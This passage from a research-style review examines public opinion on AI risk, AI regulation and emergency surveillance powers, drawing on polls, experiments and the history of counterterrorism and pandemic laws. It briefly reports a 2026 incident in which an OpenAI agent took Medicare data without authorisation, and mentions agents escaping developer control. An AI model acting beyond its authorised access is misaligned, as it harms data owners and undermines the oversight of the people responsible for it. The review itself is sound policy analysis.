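| Quinnipiac | How concerned are you that future AI systems could threaten human survival? | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac | Which concerns you more: humans using AI to harm humanity, or autonomous AI agents doing so? | 52% humans, 33% agents |
| Quinnipiac | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
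| AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast, too slow or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow, 27% about right |
| AP-NORC | How important is it that the government keeps AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |

These answers reflect worries about jobs as well as fear of dangerous AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about as many people wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers as wanted it to prioritise keeping AI under human control. A truck driver, for example, may think AI is developing too fast because of self-driving trucks.

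Concern about AI was high throughout 2026 but doesn't seem to have risen much. In February, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*. AP-NORC's figure from October was almost the same, although the answer options differed. In March, 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The figure was 53% in September, after a series of warnings about rogue AI agents. The warnings may still have increased fears about the more distant future, which a question about daily life wouldn't measure.

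Support for regulation has grown more clearly. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the share of Americans who wanted more regulation of AI rose from 60% in December 2025 to 66% in October 2026. Under the bell-curve assumption, this is a shift of about 0.16 standard deviations, the same as the average shift after an Islamist attack. But the change took place over ten months, so it could have had many causes.

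People can want rules for AI without being afraid of it. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* covers an August 2026 survey in which 56% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest (in 2024, Democrats were more confident than Republicans). Still, 57% of Republicans and 62% of Democrats wanted strict regulation.

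### A conjoint experiment in seven countries

Most polls cover one policy at a time, so they show little about what people would give up for it. Conjoint experiments, which researchers also used during the pandemic, address this by having people choose between policy packages. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

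Participants compared pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal had three features with two versions each:

- the aim was innovation or safety
- the government or technology firms were in charge
- the rules were national or international

This makes eight possible proposals. One participant might have to choose between national government rules that put safety first and international government rules that put innovation first. If they choose the first, we can't tell whether it's because it prioritizes safety or because it is national. But the experiment combines the features at random, so across thousands of choices, safety proposals are international, or government-run, about as often as innovation proposals are. If people still choose the safety proposals more often, the aim must be the reason.

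Participants chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals (roughly 56% to 44%). Their preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. The preference for safety may be stronger than the 12-point gap suggests, because both proposals in a pair could have the same aim. If that was true of half the pairs, participants chose the safety proposal in about 62% of the rest.

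People in the UK, Germany and the United States preferred safety most strongly. In China, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology firms regulate themselves, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference about who should be in charge.

People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to agree that it requires regulation, and they preferred safety over innovation more strongly. People who found AI's consequences unpredictable or expected it to affect them personally also had a stronger preference for safety. These links are correlations, because the experiment randomised the proposals but not how dangerous people thought AI was. Dislike of technology companies could lead people both to see more risk and to want more rules, but trust in those companies wasn't significantly related to support for regulation, which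 makes this explanation less likely.

Trust in government made no significant difference either. In the American research after 9/11, by contrast, distrustful people refused to give up liberties even when they felt threatened. The difference may be that people don't need to trust the government to want it to restrain someone else.

Participants answered separately about AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, and they preferred safety in all three. The policing result doesn't show whether people who fear AI want the police to use less of it. Participants may want stricter limits on police AI, but Lundgren and Tallberg define the safety aim as ensuring public safety, so some may have thought of safety from criminals.

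### Why might fear of AI go with support for military AI?

In the nine-country survey on military AI, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues expected. The two studies don't contradict each other, since a person can want safety rules for military AI and still want the army to use it.

Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity. If AI is dangerous, they may not want their own army to be without it. This fits Gallup's finding that more Americans would support autonomous weapons if other countries built them first. But if necessity were the main reason, people who distrust Russia and China should also be clearly more supportive, and in the same survey they weren't.

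The statistical method may explain part of the result. Jungherr and colleagues examined perceived benefits and risks together, so they were in effect comparing people who saw different risks but the same benefits. Suppose that, on 7-point scales:

support = 2 + 0.5 × benefits + 0.1 × risks

In an invented example, a worried person who rates the benefits at 3 and the risks at 6 would have a support score of 4.1, while an enthusiast who rates the benefits at 6 and the risks at 2 would score 5.2. The worried person is less supportive overall, even though risk has a positive effect in the formula.

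An American poll from March 2026 fits this explanation. People who wouldn't want AI to handle their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose using it to analyse military data, according to CBS News' *poll analysis on what things AI, rather than people, should do*.

Some people choose high numbers whatever the question is, which could also explain why they report both high risk and high support. "Risk" can also mean different things to different people. Someone who fears that a foreign army will misuse AI has a reason to want it for their own army, but someone who fears that nobody can control AI has a reason to keep it away from weapons.

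The positive link is therefore weak evidence that an AI crisis would raise support for military AI. Stronger evidence would require a study of how the same people, or randomly chosen groups, react when the danger from AI seems to grow.

### The Medicare breach

Lundgren and Tallberg compare AI to nuclear energy, where dramatic events have strongly influenced opinion on regulation. An incident in Australia is a first test of whether the same happens with AI. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent took information without authorisation from a public website of statistics about Medicare, Australia's health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government only in September, and apologised for the breach and its slow response, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

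The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has repeatedly asked people whether AI's potential risks to society outweigh its potential benefits. Its *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* shows that the share who thought the risks were greater rose from 52% in 2024 to 64% in March 2026. In the next survey, it was 65%, according to Xinhua's *Majority of Australians believe AI risks outweigh benefits* (November 2026).

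If the breach had moved opinion as much as the average Islamist attack, the 64% would have risen to about 70%. The breach apparently had a much smaller effect, or none. But Xinhua doesn't date the interviews, so some may have taken place before the public knew about the breach. Also, the question is about AI in general, and many Australians worry mainly about its effect on jobs.

Even if the timing was right, this is a mild test. Nobody was hurt, the public heard about the breach three months late, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called its direct implications minor. The public might react very differently to an AI incident that killed people.

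The Australian government still responded forcefully, with plans to create an AI safety regulator and set binding standards for companies that want to operate the most advanced models in the country. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to tell the government quickly about security incidents. The government also accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, including one that suggests a new offence of "failure to prevent" for developers that don't take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

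These measures target developers, not the public. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity and home affairs, came closest to proposing a new state use of AI when he suggested that the government use it to find security flaws in software before others do, which would not involve surveillance of people.

The breach probably gave the government an opportunity more than it changed voters' minds. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Albanese was already pushing for AI safeguards. Voters already favoured them too. In February, when Minderoo (2026), an Australian foundation, asked Australians to choose between strict and minimal rules, 69% chose strict ones, and that share had been rising.

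### The PHP emergency

Security researchers using AI found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. PHP's developers released emergency fixes on 21 October 2026, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). No model had misbehaved, but many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit the flaws before website owners could install the fixes. In Australia, several government websites went offline for urgent repairs, Information Age reports.

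The Quinnipiac, CBS News and AP-NORC polls all came out before the emergency, so they can't show whether it changed opinion. The emergency is also a poor comparison with a terrorist attack, because the feared mass attacks had not happened by 26 October, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

After the Medicare breach, Australia could direct new rules at a known company. In the PHP emergency, the potential attackers were unknown and could have used models from any developer. If such attackers shut down hospitals, a government might want to monitor who uses AI and for what. This is an inference, since the actual emergency didn't get that far.

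### The order to withdraw Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government is licensing models in practice.

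A panel survey happens to cover this period. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked Americans about AI regulation in February and March 2026, and again from 16 June to 19 July, starting four days after the order. The centre's *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) gives these results, with about 1,300 people in each wave:

| View | February–March | June–July | Change (95% confidence interval) |
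|---|---|---|---|
| Says the government regulates AI too little | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) |
| Says the government regulates AI too much | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) |
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (+6.9 to +16.6) |

The survey shows no sign that the order made Americans think regulation had gone too far. It could detect shifts in opinion, since it picked up a large change on data centres. But the waves were about four months apart, the question didn't mention the order, and many respondents may never have heard of it. The result rules out a large backlash against regulation over those months, but it doesn't rule out a small effect of the order.

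Support for government control of developers was high at the time. In a June poll by AIPI, an advocacy group, voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22% (*AI Safety Majority Report*, 2026). If an AI crisis had the same effect on opinion as an average Islamist attack, that 65% would rise to about 71%, while support for independent safety standards, at 86% in Quinnipiac's poll, would rise only to about 89%. Both estimates use the effect size for terrorism because the AI polls measure support for these rules, not how a crisis changes it.

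People who support required reviews of AI models don't necessarily want officials to be able to order a model withdrawn. Navigator Research found that Americans most trust independent experts from outside government and the AI industry to regulate AI. Emergency powers also seem less popular than required reviews. In ITIF's survey, more people opposed than supported using emergency powers against AI companies, though the survey dealt mostly with military uses.

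A government can also use its power over developers to weaken safeguards, as the Pentagon tried to do in its dispute with Anthropic. If voters support stronger government control of AI companies because they fear AI, they could end up giving the state better access to coercive AI.

### Would people accept more surveillance to stop dangerous AI?

The evidence on this question is indirect. Studies have measured how terrorism affects support for AI surveillance and how disease affects willingness to accept phone tracking, but studies and polls on AI risk mostly cover regulation, military uses and the pace of development. We therefore have to estimate how an AI crisis would affect support for monitoring the public from findings about other threats, and there are reasons to doubt that those findings apply to AI.

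People tend to support an intrusive measure only if they think it works. Watching the public would do little to stop an AI agent that escapes its developer's control, but it might catch someone who uses AI to attack a power grid. More Americans in Quinnipiac's poll worried about people using AI to do harm (52%) than about autonomous agents (33%), which could matter a great deal for support for surveillance. An attack by people using AI might affect that support much as other terrorism does, while an accident at an AI company would give people less reason to accept being watched.

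Unlike security cameras used against terrorism, AI surveillance would also use the technology that people are afraid of, and someone frightened by AI may not want the police to have more of it. Rules for developers don't raise this concern. In the threshold model from the pandemic research, an AI crisis could raise both the risk a person perceives and the level of risk at which they would accept AI surveillance, leaving their support unchanged.

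Americans' worries about AI already include surveillance. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 69% of Americans expected AI to harm personal privacy and data security over the next ten years, and only 6% expected it to help. The balance of opinion was worse than for any of the other 12 areas in the survey, including jobs. YouGov (2026) found in March that 47% of Americans expected AI to affect society negatively and 16% positively, and that more supported than opposed limits on the military's use of AI tools.

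An AI crisis therefore seems more likely to raise support for controlling developers than for surveilling the public, at least if people blame a company. If they blame terrorists or a foreign government, the way those threats affect public opinion is probably a better guide to their response than today's polls about AI.

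## Do opinion and emergency powers return to normal when the threat fades?

Opinion and law can change at very different speeds after a crisis. A voter's support for phone monitoring can end overnight, but the monitoring can continue until the law authorizing it expires or legislators repeal it.

### The months after the London bombings

Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic (2023) found in *Wait and See?* that support for restrictive measures rose over several weeks after the London bombings of 7 July 2005 and stayed high. They used the same British Social Attitudes survey as Norris and compared people interviewed before the attack with three later groups: those interviewed in the first week, in the rest of the first month, and from then until 24 November.

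In the first week after the attack, people thought another was much more likely, but they were not significantly more supportive of most restrictive measures, such as compulsory identity cards, bans on protests or detention without trial. Support for these measures rose over the following weeks to about 0.4 standard deviations above its level before the attack, and it was still clearly above that level in the last period. Trust in other people and support for aggressive military action instead rose at once and then faded.

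Epifanio and colleagues conclude that the public waits for information instead of reacting in fear. Newspapers mostly described the attack in the first week and discussed countermeasures later, so the media may have changed people's minds. A widely reported speech by Prime Minister Tony Blair about new powers made no visible difference.

The first-week result is weaker than it sounds because it rests on only about 240 interviews. The estimate for the privacy measures was positive and converts to roughly 0.16 standard deviations, the same as the effect of an average Islamist attack. Support may therefore have risen by a typical amount immediately and then risen further.

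The survey ended after four and a half months, and few others have followed opinion even that long. *Are the effects of terrorism short lived* (2023) names only two studies of how long the effects last, both on the London bombings.

### Three years after 9/11

Davis's National Civil Liberties Survey covers a longer period. Interviewers spoke to about 1,450 Americans between November 2001 and January 2002, then interviewed some of them again in 2003 and 2004, adding new respondents each time. The table shows the share who chose a civil liberty over a security measure.

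| Subject | Late 2001 | 2004, original respondents | 2004, new respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil liberties in general | 55% | 54% | 42% |
| Wiretapping | 65% | 67% | 61% |
| National identity cards | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Indefinite detention of non-citizens | 51% | 61% | 62% |
| Teachers' right to criticise US policy | 38% | 53% | 48% |

People became more protective of teachers and detainees, but their views on surveillance hardly changed. The perceived threat had barely faded, though. In late 2001, about 85% were concerned about another attack, and about 80% still were in 2004. The steady views on surveillance therefore don't show that opinion stays the same when a threat fades.

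In the panel, people whose trust in the government fell between 2003 and 2004 became more protective of civil liberties, while changes in concern about an attack had no clear effect. But only 349 of the original respondents took part in 2004. On the general question, those returning respondents were 12 points more protective of liberty than the new respondents, so the people who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed.

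### American polls from 1995 to 2023

Polls from before 2001 give a better idea of what "normal" was. In April 1995, the month of the Oklahoma City bombing, 53% of Americans with an opinion thought the average person would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism. That figure had fallen to 32% by March 1996 and was still 32% in April 1997. Pew asked the question again after 9/11 and got 55% in September 2001 and 40% in 2011. The Pew figures include people with no opinion, which makes them slightly lower than they would otherwise be. Within ten years of 9/11, opinion had therefore moved much, but not all, of the way back to its level in the late 1990s.

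Slightly different wording can hide this pattern. When pollsters asked whether people would be willing to give up some liberties if necessary, 57% agreed in April 1995 and 58% in August 1996.

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a University of Chicago research organisation, has asked since 2011 whether the government must sometimes sacrifice rights and freedoms to fight terrorism. *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (2023) reports the newest figures.

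| Year | Sometimes necessary, all adults | Sometimes necessary, Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 64% | 69% |
| 2013 | 59% | not reported |
| 2015 | 54% | 62% |
| 2021 | 54% | 46% |
| 2023 | about 50% | 44% |

Most of the decline after 2015 happened among Republicans. In 2021, 64% of Democrats still thought such sacrifices were sometimes necessary, much as in earlier years, according to AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021). Republicans may have become less trusting of the government under President Biden, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a Democrat was also president in 2011 and 2015.

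The 2015 poll took place in December, a month after the attacks in Paris. AP-NORC reports that 20% of Americans had a great deal of concern that they or a relative could become a victim of terrorism, up from 10% in 2013. Yet fewer people than in 2013 thought sacrifices were necessary, which seems to contradict the research on threat. A change of method could have hidden an increase, because interviewers read the questions aloud in 2013, while many people answered online in 2015.

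Much of the apparent drop in support for rights on another AP-NORC question could come from a change in the answer options. In 2013, 58% thought protecting rights was more important than keeping people safe from terrorists, and 37% thought the opposite. In 2015, 27% put rights first and 42% put safety first. But 31% rated them equally in 2015, compared with 5% who volunteered that answer in 2013, so the later poll probably offered it as an option.

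### The effect of Snowden's disclosures

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. *Balancing act* (Tompson, Agiesta and Benz, 2013) compared answers to the same questions in 2011 and 2013. The last column gives the change under the bell-curve assumption.

| View | 2011 | 2013 | Change (d) |
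|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes listening to calls within the US without a warrant | 65% | 71% | +0.17 |
| Opposes reading emails sent within the US without a warrant | 55% | 62% | +0.18 |
| Opposes monitoring citizens' internet searches without a warrant | 37% | 50% | +0.33 |
| Protecting rights is more important than safety from terrorists | 54% | 58% | +0.10 |

Opposition to monitoring calls and emails grew by about as much as an average Islamist attack raises support for security measures, and opposition to monitoring searches grew by twice as much. Snowden's disclosures may not explain the whole increase, since the surveys were two years apart.

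The change was also limited to surveillance of communications. More than 70% supported surveillance cameras in public places in both years, and about as many supported recording licence plates in areas at risk of a terrorist attack. People seem to have reacted to the kind of surveillance in the news without turning against surveillance in general.

In 2013, 49% of adults supported listening to calls made abroad. By 2023, fewer than a third supported warrantless monitoring of calls, emails or internet searches, even when these took place outside the United States. Support did not return to earlier levels after the disclosures, though the switch to a partly online survey may also have contributed to this decline.

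### The ratchet argument

Many civil libertarians fear that even if opinion recovers, the law won't. A ratchet is a tool that turns in only one direction, and the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A crisis makes people more willing to accept intrusive measures, and the government adopts them.
2. The danger fades, but the agencies that use the new powers want to keep them.
3. A politician who ends a power will get the blame if an attack follows, while one who keeps a useless power will rarely pay for it.
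4. People get used to the power and stop noticing it.
5. The next crisis adds new powers to the ones that remain.

A government can give up some surveillance powers after each crisis and still end up with more than it had before. Suppose its powers stand at 2 on a scale from 0 to 10. A crisis raises them to 6, and afterwards they fall to 4. The next crisis raises them to 8, and afterwards they fall to 6.

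The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2007) reject this argument. They point out that American governments have often given up emergency powers. Abraham Lincoln's suspension of habeas corpus (the right to challenge one's detention in court) ended after the Civil War, and Americans had more civil liberties at the end of the twentieth century than at its start, despite two world wars. Political inertia can keep old powers in place, but it may also stop a government from adopting new ones that it needs. And when a government keeps a power after an emergency, it may have learned that the power is useful.

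Posner and Vermeule also think that judges and legislators should largely defer to the executive in an emergency, because the executive has better information and can act faster, and judges who can't see the intelligence may do more harm by intervening. This argument is most convincing in the first days of a crisis. It is much weaker years later, when there has been time to collect evidence and the officials who say a power works are often the ones who want to keep it.

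The history of emergency powers in the United States, France and Britain gives some support to each side.

### The United States, 2001–2026

President Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, six weeks after the 9/11 attacks. The NSA later used Section 215 of the act to collect phone records in bulk. Congress added a second major power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, in 2008. It did so after the post-9/11 investigations exposed a gap between foreign and domestic intelligence, according to CSIS's *Reforming Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*. Section 702 lets agencies obtain foreigners' communications from American companies without a court order for each target. The agencies also collect messages that Americans exchange with those foreigners.

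Congress has since taken the two powers in different directions:

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| June 2015 | Congress ends the NSA's bulk collection of phone records |
| March 2020 | Section 215 expires |
| April 2024 | Congress renews Section 702 for two years, with changes |
| June 2026 | Section 702 expires after further short extensions |

Section 215 counts against the strict version of the ratchet argument, because a central power of the war on terrorism did lapse. But the lapse took more than 18 years, and Congress ended the bulk collection only after Snowden had revealed it. The case also weakens the claim that governments keep powers because they work. In 2014, an independent federal oversight board reported that it had found no instance involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

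The government's powers under Section 702 narrowed in some ways and widened in others while the law was in force. The 2024 renewal made more than 50 reforms, according to House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes one page fact sheet on FISA Section 702*. But Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, testified that it also greatly expanded the range of companies the government can compel to help. Searches for Americans' data by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Goitein warns that the FBI has failed to record all its searches, so the true number may be much higher.

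The power expired on 12 June 2026 because Congress couldn't agree on an extension. A week earlier, seven Republican senators had joined Democrats to block one, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) reports that the House also failed to pass a short extension the day before the deadline.

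*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) describes how Democratic support for renewing domestic spy powers collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a loyalist housing official, to lead the intelligence community temporarily. Distrust explains this better than a fading threat does, since the United States had carried out air strikes on Iran that year. Similarly, people in Davis's panel became more protective of liberty as their trust fell.

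The surveillance itself continued. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a court had reportedly approved it in March for a year, and that the law lets agencies continue until such approvals expire. After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, and it had about 350,000 targets in 2025. Two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

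In November, intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the power, and some members wanted to add it to the annual defence bill. Demand Progress and 26 other groups opposed this. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) cites the outcry over Flock's licence plate cameras as evidence that Americans don't want mass surveillance. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided.

Officials say that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702. If so, Posner and Vermeule could reasonably argue that Congress kept renewing it because it was useful. But the figure doesn't measure how much of that information analysts could have obtained with individual court orders.

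### France, 2015–2025

France fits the ratchet argument best. On the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015, the government declared a state of emergency, which let officials search homes and confine people to a particular place without a judge's approval. On 14 July 2016, President François Hollande announced that the emergency would end later that month. That evening, an attacker in Nice killed 86 people, and parliament extended the emergency again.

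France's state of emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials now needed a judge's approval to search a home, for instance. Several of these powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but parliament extended them and then made them permanent in July 2021. France gave up the strongest powers but kept weaker ones, much like the fall from 6 to 4 in the numerical example.

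France similarly allowed a trial of AI surveillance to outlast the event used to justify it, though there was no new emergency. A law of May 2023 let police and transport operators test software that scans live camera footage for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags, but it did not allow facial recognition. The government cited the 2024 Paris Olympics as the reason for the trial, but the law let it run until March 2025, more than six months after the Games.

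Parliament then voted to extend the trial to 2027 as part of a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council struck out the extension in April 2025 because it had too little to do with the original bill. The government responded by putting an extension to the end of 2027 into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics. The council's decision shows that courts can interrupt the renewal of temporary powers, but the council ruled on parliamentary procedure, not on whether the software was acceptable.

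### Britain's pandemic powers

In Britain, most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act lapsed. Parliament passed the act in March 2020 with a two-year time limit. It let officials detain people who might be infectious and let ministers ban gatherings. The government ended some powers early, and most of the rest expired in March 2022. The contact-tracing app for England and Wales closed in April 2023.

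This supports Posner and Vermeule, although the 1984 public health law that ministers used to make most lockdown rules in England remains in force. A future government could therefore impose another lockdown without much delay.

The pandemic powers may have lapsed because almost everyone felt the restrictions. Voters knew when they couldn't visit their parents, so a politician could gain support by ending the rules. But few French voters expected the police to search their homes, and few Americans could tell whether an agency had read their emails. The third step of the ratchet argument, that politicians have little to gain from ending a power, is therefore much more plausible for surveillance than for lockdowns.

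The nature of the threat may also matter, because hospitals could see COVID-19 patient numbers fall, but nobody can show that terrorism is over. Three cases are too few to separate these explanations.

### Are AI systems harder to withdraw than legal powers?

A power with an expiry date ends unless legislators renew it, but a camera network usually keeps running until somebody cancels the contract or switches it off. Once the cameras are in place, a government can also add new uses cheaply. The French trial mostly needed new software for existing cameras, and the use of licence plate readers spread from terrorism investigations to ordinary crime.

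Governments can also use data collected in an emergency for new purposes. In January 2021, Singapore's government acknowledged that police could obtain data from its contact-tracing programme for criminal investigations, although it had earlier said the data would be used only for contact tracing. Parliament then limited this use to serious crimes.

Public opinion may also favour systems that already exist. Epifanio and colleagues cite research by Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza, who found that Americans become more supportive of harsh counterterrorism measures once these are in place. The National Policing Institute's survey fits this, since most respondents opposed plate readers but nearly 60% wanted to keep existing programmes.

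Other evidence suggests that governments can withdraw surveillance technology fairly easily. Dozens of American cities have dropped their license-plate readers, and Britain closed its contact-tracing app. The NSA's reformed phone-records system had technical problems and produced little useful intelligence. The agency had stopped using it by early 2019, about a year before the law authorizing it, Section 215, expired.

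How hard an AI system is to withdraw probably depends on who runs it. A police force that owns its cameras, software and data can keep using them even if the supplier objects. If the system depends on a model running on a company's servers, the company can cut off access within hours. Anthropic cut off access to its two most advanced models this way in June 2026, though on the government's orders.

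## Can public opinion restrain a government's use of coercive AI in a crisis?

In the weeks after 11 September 2001, American politicians and voters largely agreed on how to respond. The Patriot Act passed the Senate by 98 to 1 and the House by 357 to 66, and 86% of Americans favoured more technological surveillance in public places, as Malhotra and Popp note in *Bridging Partisan Divisions over Antiterrorism Policies* (2012).

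Congress may have given frightened voters what they wanted, or voters may have wanted it because leaders of both parties told them it was necessary. If voters mostly adopt their leaders' views, public opinion can do little to restrain leaders who agree with each other.

### Do leaders shape public opinion or respond to it?

The political scientist John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people take their views on policy from politicians, whose arguments reach them through the news. People tend to accept arguments from their own side and reject those from the other. When both parties' leaders agree, people who follow the news hear one message and move towards it, but they divide along party lines when the leaders disagree.

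Adam Berinsky's *In Time of War* (2009) argues that people judge a war less by its costs than by which politicians support it. In a 2004 survey, he told some Americans how many of their soldiers had died in Iraq. Many had guessed wrong, but learning the true number barely changed their support for the war.

Changes in opinion on the Patriot Act fit this account. Brooks and Manza, in *Whose Rights?*, tracked opinion from 2007 to 2010 and found a trend in only one group, self-identified liberals, who became less hostile to the act from 2009. President Obama took office that January. Familiarity with the law can't easily explain the change, since other groups would have become familiar with it too. But liberals may have trusted the new administration with the powers without being persuaded by anyone's arguments.

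Others argue that voters set limits that leaders must respect, because politicians who ignore them lose elections. In a 2018 referendum, Dutch voters narrowly rejected a law that gave the intelligence services new powers to collect data in bulk. The vote was only advisory, so the government kept the law, but it tightened some of the limits on collection. Parliament abolished advisory referendums the same year.

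People can also change their minds about a threat without a politician's help. In a 2019 experiment, Silverman, Kent and Gelpi told some of their 1,250 American participants the true odds of dying in a terrorist attack. According to Peace Science Digest's *Facts Change Americans’ Beliefs About the Actual Risks of Terrorism*, the statistics reduced the perception of terrorism as an important priority by 10 percentage points. The drop was half as large when a member of Congress or a senior officer endorsed the figures. Participants still held their new beliefs two weeks later.

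Silverman and colleagues also cite earlier research that describes the American overreaction to terrorism as "bottom-up", with politicians responding to the public's fears more than creating them. If that is right, a government that responds to public opinion isn't necessarily restrained by it, because frightened voters can push a reluctant leader towards harsher measures.

Voters may also care more about results than about rights. *Government Performance and Democracy* (Becher, Longuet Marx and colleagues) reports an experiment during the pandemic in which 22,500 people in 12 countries used information about both health and the economy to evaluate their governments. A government whose surveillance seemed to stop attacks might therefore lose few votes over it.

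Both accounts have exceptions, but they suggest that public opinion restrains a government most effectively when prominent politicians oppose the government. Voters then hear arguments against the new powers and have someone else to vote for. In the first weeks after a major attack, voters may not hear those arguments or have an alternative to vote for.

### What lowers support for intrusive measures?

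If threat raises support for intrusive measures, convincing people that the danger is smaller should reduce that support. Malhotra and Popp tested this several years after 9/11 by randomly varying what a representative sample of Americans was told about the likelihood of another attack. When people came to see an attack as less likely, their support for anti-terrorism policies fell substantially.

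The effect appeared mainly among Democrats who thought another attack was likely. START's *Bridging Partisan Division over Anti-Terrorism Policies*, the study's data page, lists this pattern among the hypotheses, so it is less likely to be a chance finding in one subgroup. The pattern also fits Hetherington and Suhay's view that threat mainly changes the minds of people who would otherwise object. For many Republicans, support for these policies probably depended less on expecting an attack.

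Accurate statistics can calm people who overestimate a small danger, but such reassurance has limits in a crisis. After a series of attacks, the danger may really have grown, and the government usually knows more about it than its critics do.

Critics can instead warn people about the measures, which raises what Trüdinger calls liberty threat. In *The Health of Democracies during the Pandemic*, Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues tested such warnings on about 8,200 people in France, Germany, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States in March and April 2020. Their main pandemic study used a separate experiment, which raised fear of the virus.

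Half of the participants, chosen at random, read about drastic measures in East Asia. South Korea had published detailed information about infected people, while China had forced people into state quarantine and checked temperatures from house to house. These participants also read warnings from groups such as Human Rights Watch that such policies could permanently erode civil liberties. The other half read none of this.

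| Outcome | Effect of the information (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Worry that the government will misuse the data later | +0.26 |
| Worry that people won't recover the rights they gave up | +0.08 |
| Willingness to sacrifice rights in general | −0.06 |
| Willingness to sacrifice privacy | −0.07 |
| Willingness to give up freedom of movement | −0.05 |
| Willingness to curtail democratic rights and institutions | +0.01 (not significant) |

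The warning made people much more worried about misuse but only slightly less willing to give up privacy. It did not clearly change the share who wanted a link to a contact-tracing app. One reason may be that participants also saw graphs suggesting that China and South Korea had contained the virus, so they learned both that harsh measures were dangerous and that they might work.

The information did not increase support for democratic procedures either. The study had enough participants to detect quite a small effect, so this null result is fairly convincing. People may not have connected phone tracking in South Korea with elections or a free press at home.

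If an average Islamist attack raised support for a measure from 50% to about 56%, a warning with the same effect as this one had on privacy would lower it only to about 54%.

### Evidence of abuse in China

Warnings seem to have a larger effect when they describe what people's own government has done. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance?*, ran the same experiment on two samples of Chinese internet users in March and April 2023, with 2,133 people in total. Everyone read that cameras, facial recognition and health codes (phone-based passes that determined where people could go) helped catch criminals and control the pandemic.

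One group read nothing more. A second read that the state used the technology to collect and analyse citizens' daily activities. A third read that the state had suppressed dissent, for example by using health codes to stop people from travelling to withdraw their own money from banks. A fourth group read both. The examples came from Chinese state media.

Participants then rated four kinds of surveillance from 1 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly support). The last column is a rough conversion based on the reported standard errors.

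| Measure | Average support | Effect of reading about monitoring | Effect of reading about repression | Effect of reading about both | Both, as Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras in public places | 3.35 | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.21 |
| Cameras in residential areas | 3.30 | −0.08 | −0.12 | −0.14 | −0.24 |
| Tracking phone locations | 2.7 | −0.14 | −0.16 | −0.27 | −0.36 |
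| Monitoring phone use | 2.2 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.22 | −0.27 |

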